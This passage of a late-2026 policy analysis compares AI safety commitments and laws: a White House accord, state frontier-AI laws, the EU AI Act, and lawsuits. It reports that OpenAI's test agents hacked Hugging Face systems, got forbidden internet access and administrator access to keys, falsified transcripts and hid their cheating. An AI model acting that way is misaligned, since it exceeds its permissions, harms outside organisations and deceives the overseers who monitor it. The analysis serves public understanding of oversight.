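The accord's best feature is that it covers training as well as deployment, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall within it. Its structure is also sensible and resembles one that banks use, in which one team manages a risk, another checks the first, and auditors check both. But a bank's auditors can compare its conduct with detailed rules set by somebody else. Under the accord, auditors would mostly check whether a company's controls do what the company intended.

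A company that ignores the voluntary accord on AI standards faces no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. Such policing may work for a failure that embarrasses a company publicly, but it will do little about a weakness that nobody outside has noticed, and the competitors best placed to notice one lack access.

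The promises may be weakly enforceable under American law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and breaking a public promise sometimes counts as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission.

Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement".

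Reactions to the accord depended on what people thought it was for. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg made much the same point to reporters. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm to Americans.

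#### Who has complied so far?

The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in outside evaluators, and the accord allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so METR and OpenAI's other assessors may count. The accord probably had little to do with this, because Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before they went to the White House. Amodei has since written that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who visits once a year would also satisfy the accord.

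Each company also has a committee that might qualify: Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's committee belongs to the foundation, not the company's own board, so OpenAI would have to argue that the committee meets the requirement or create another.

Meta and xAI would have to change more than the other laboratories to meet the accord's terms. The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body at xAI, so naming an auditor and a committee would be a real change there. The committee would be in a difficult position at either company because Musk and Zuckerberg could vote out a director who blocked a release.

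### An industry standards body

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They have tried something similar before. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop best practices, and Meta and Amazon joined in 2024. The forum has published useful technical reports, but it cannot make members follow them.

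Google's FARO would be more formal. Industry would pay for it and the government would supervise it. Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that the model was ready. An established audit firm would check the developer once a year, at first mainly to see whether it had followed its own stated process. Google also wants three procedural protections for audited companies.

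Finance has a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The brokers fund it, but industry funding is not a serious objection by itself, because fees from banks and other firms also pay for Britain's official financial regulator. FINRA's detailed rulebook and its power to fine brokers or ban them from the business matter more.

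FARO would start without an equivalent rulebook, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure many of the risks. Under Google's plan, it would also lack a general power to block a model. If a developer certified a model that later proved dangerous, FARO could presumably object, but the public would already be using it. Anthropic's plan deals better with assessors' incentives. It would assign them to companies at random, so they could not win more business by being lenient.

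### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks thinks Amodei's plan is really meant to protect Anthropic from competition. He argues that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many small companies that customise models for business could not. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has made a similar charge. Pielemeier and colleagues link to a Cohere post about who gets to define the rules for AI.

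A fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a large laboratory's, which supports Sacks's argument. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a laboratory with $10 billion and half for a start-up with $20 million. But the start-up would bear this cost only if the rules applied to it. Amodei would require testing only for models above a certain amount of computing power, which a typical start-up never approaches.

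Anthropic gave a similar reply when Sacks accused it of regulatory capture in October 2025. Amodei pointed out that SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

This is a good answer if lawmakers draft the exemption carefully and keep it up to date. Suppose a law sets its threshold at the amount of computing power that $100 million buys today. If the price of computing halves every two years, training a model at that threshold will cost only $25 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Sacks would also have a point if each customised copy of a large model counted as a new model that needed its own audit. But a generous exemption is risky, because small models that anyone can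 download and modify may have few safeguards.

Pacing is a more subtle case. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is true for whichever company is ahead, because the leader keeps its lead if everybody slows down equally. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic could gain from a slowdown even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

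On the other hand, a government with the power to block dangerous models would probably use it first on the most capable ones, and Anthropic has already had a model suspended. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could ask for something much less risky to itself. Most of the large developers also opposed SB 1047, which would be surprising if they saw safety laws as a way to drive out small ones.

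Strictly, regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The White House accord fits this definition better than Amodei's proposed law does. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves, and they, not Congress, will now work out the standards. Sacks welcomed the accord and attacked the law, although start-ups had no more say in the accord than in the law. As Sacks may reply, a voluntary accord imposes no costs on start-ups, but it also lets the largest companies decide how far to restrain themselves.

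### Do calls for law excuse inaction?

A company that asks Congress for limits could often adopt some of them without waiting for a law. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman's November warning with "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Amodei has answered this sort of complaint by saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He is right, and voluntary limits are therefore insufficient, but that doesn't explain why a company should wait for the law before adopting them.

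Anthropic already follows part of the law it proposes, since it publishes risk assessments and has evaluators inside the company. The criticism that it is waiting for legislation applies best to the speed limit. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. A longer wait would reduce Anthropic's lead, which is a valid reason for wanting rivals to wait as well, but the company could still try 30 days and see what happened.

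OpenAI can also point to sacrifices. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". He also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

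Those decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes slow down without a law. The November memo is a weaker reply to the charge, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires something close to its second principle, that a laboratory should prove its safeguards before crossing a new threshold. The first principle is new. OpenAI could act on it alone by publishing the limit it would accept today, even if it promised to stay below that limit only while its rivals did.

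## What does the law require of them?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make some of the AI companies' older promises compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Congress hasn't passed any of the limits that the companies' leaders now ask for.

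### Which promises became duties?

The companies that signed up at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish one and comply with it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use.

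SB 53 also strengthens the 2023 promise to report on what models can do. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably violate the law today, though the company might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't count as deployment.

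Other promises are still voluntary. None of the three states sets a minimum standard for securing model weights or requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. A commitment to pause is enforceable only while the company keeps it in its framework. OpenAI's framework still contains one for models that reach its Critical threshold, so California could in principle sue the company for ignoring it.

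California's legislators knew SB 53 required little of AI laboratories. An analysis for the California State Assembly says the bill takes "a very light-touch approach" and is much narrower than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Late amendments weakened it further. According to a California Legislature summary, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential.

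### The four laws compared

Governor Hochul signed the final, amended version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate (2026) published its text. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice describes how a developer can meet the AI Act's more general duties.

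| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | Framework; risk summaries with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
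| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | None, but the Code normally requires outside evaluation of models |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the most serious risks; anonymous channel | Nothing in the Act | As in California | EU whistleblower directive; the Code forbids retaliation |
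| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

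The European threshold for computing power is one-tenth of the American one, and it has no revenue test, so it covers some developers that the state laws do not. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment switched the test to revenue, which exempts small companies however capable their models are. The final act also omits the original audit and whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

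The penalties differ much more than the duties. For a laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3%). The state fines could still add up, because none of the three laws defines a single violation, and an attorney general might count each model or each broken promise separately.

From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The new office's power to make rules matters more, because the office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. New York's law could therefore become the strictest of the three.

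### Complying with rules the company wrote

All three state laws punish a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but none sets the standard the framework must meet.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking ability, and a new model scores 60%. If the company releases the model anyway, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the company first raises its limit to 70%, and publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, the release is lawful even though the model is just as dangerous.

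California, New York and Illinois have almost identical rules on changing a framework, and none of them requires an official to approve a change or find the justification convincing. The framework must still cover all ten topics, so a company can't delete the part on internal use. The company also can't lie about its reasons, because a materially misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk is a violation.

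The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also make it unclear which version of its framework a company must follow in the meantime. A company might change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Although the laws don't say so, a court could well hold the company to the version the public could read on the day of the release, since the duty is to publish a framework as well as comply with it.

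In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop training. It published the new policy with a long explanation, which is all that California's rule on policy changes required.

Enforcement may even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because "we will test regularly" is much harder to breach than "we will test every three months". A state could now seek a fine for a lapse such as finishing a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, though the amount must reflect how serious the violation is.

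The EU is better protected against this problem. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models, so a company could follow a weak framework faithfully and still break the law. Developers that signed the Code must also send their frameworks to the AI Office and explain any changes. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but an official can object to their decision. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the state laws grants.

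The European law's duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that the company never releases, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The state laws, by contrast, expressly require frameworks to address internal use.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The auditor will see unredacted documents, report whether the company has "substantially complied", and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

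The auditor checks compliance, including compliance with the company's own framework, so a laboratory with a weak framework could still pass the audit. But the audit would at least show whether a laboratory does what it says, which outsiders have mostly had to take on trust.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. That could exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, from auditing Anthropic, but probably not METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

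### Would the Hugging Face attack have to be reported?

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
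- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It may fit the fourth, because the agents falsified some transcripts and tried to hide their cheating. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The company could reply that its agents rarely tried to deceive people and that the attack didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

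So the best-known loss of control by an AI company so far may not have been a reportable incident. That is a serious weakness in a reporting law, because reports of near misses are most useful to a regulator before anyone dies. The public also can't check which incidents companies have reported, since the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without naming companies.

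The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's rule makes it harder for a company to put off reporting until it finishes its own investigation.

### Employees' rights

SB 53 gives some employees more protection than most company policies did. A developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

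Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. The AI Safety Index gave OpenAI, Google and Meta zero for letting investigators reply to anonymous reports. If those scores are right, all three may have had to change their systems to comply.

But a covered employee is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can also report only to a short list of people, which doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore probably not help the OpenAI researcher who says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety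 Law* (2026), Illinois has nearly the same rules, which take effect in January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed a few months earlier, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. The coding model was the first to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards in such models to stop them from deceiving their developer or sabotaging its research.

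OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when a model can also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do so. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Encode's Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had also subpoenaed, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

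OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but its defence is troubling. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it was confident enough that the model lacked this ability to release it without the safeguards. Six months later, when it had a similar doubt about Astra, it tightened its controls. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, it can avoid safeguards without amending its framework.

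Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so The Midas Project couldn't take its complaint to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets" is for companies.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

States without a frontier AI law responded to the attack too. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. The letter wasn't a court order, and OpenAI kept testing Astra's hacking ability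 that month. Stopping all such tests would have left the company knowing less about how dangerous Astra was.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) was the first to go to court. On 29 September, it sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing somebody's computer without permission. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

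The law on autonomous AI removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own account partly supports this, because one of its teams noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in May. LASST may have more trouble showing that it has the right to sue, because nobody hacked its computers and the computer crime law normally gives that right to the owner of the system.

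California's own case is more serious. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), then sued the company on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

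According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to the system holding OpenAI's passwords and keys, and that some reached other organisations' employee records. If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI often lost control of its agents, and the attack on Hugging Face was an unusually serious case.

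The state is relying on general laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 provides only for a fine, while the state wants an injunction and an order for OpenAI to give up profits. It also wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations, the total would be $25 million. Public nuisance claims can also be expensive. In 2019, paint manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million to settle one that Californian cities and counties had brought over lead paint.

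These cases therefore test whether ordinary law can deal with rogue agents more than they test the new duties. A federal case may follow, as Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months, which is very little time to take a case from a document request to a penalty.

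### The order against Fable 5

The US government is the only one known to have forced a leading American laboratory to suspend a released model, and it used none of these laws. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security.

Export-control law is meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a product by notifying the company that makes it, without first writing a general rule. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses may not be enough to comply. An export restriction can therefore amount to a ban on a product that has millions of anonymous users.

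The case for applying the law to a chatbot is less clear. Anthropic's customers receive answers, not the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated using software over the internet differently from exporting it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. Companies would also find it harder to challenge an order in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual kind of judicial review.

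The Fable line continued after the order, and a later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December. But the episode showed that the U.S. government can stop a release within days. A company that knows this may cooperate without an order, as OpenAI did when it limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The power has serious defects as a safety mechanism. The law doesn't specify what level of danger justifies an order or what test a model must pass, so a company can't know in advance what would be acceptable, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating competitors equally. The power also does little about a company's internal use of its model, because export controls would apply to that use mainly through any foreign employees with access.

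### The bills in Congress

The three federal bills would give the government a more orderly version of this power through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws. The differences below come from the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive contents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
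| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would change releases the most, because a company would need permission before releasing a model, whereas the state laws mostly let it release the model and explain itself. However, a rule about releases doesn't cover internal tests.

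The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be more able to notice trouble there and, unlike METR at Anthropic, would not need the company's permission to stay. Under its liability rule, Hugging Face could also seek compensation for an agent's unintended break-in without proving that OpenAI knowingly caused it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, six months after Illinois begins requiring audits.

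None of this is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.
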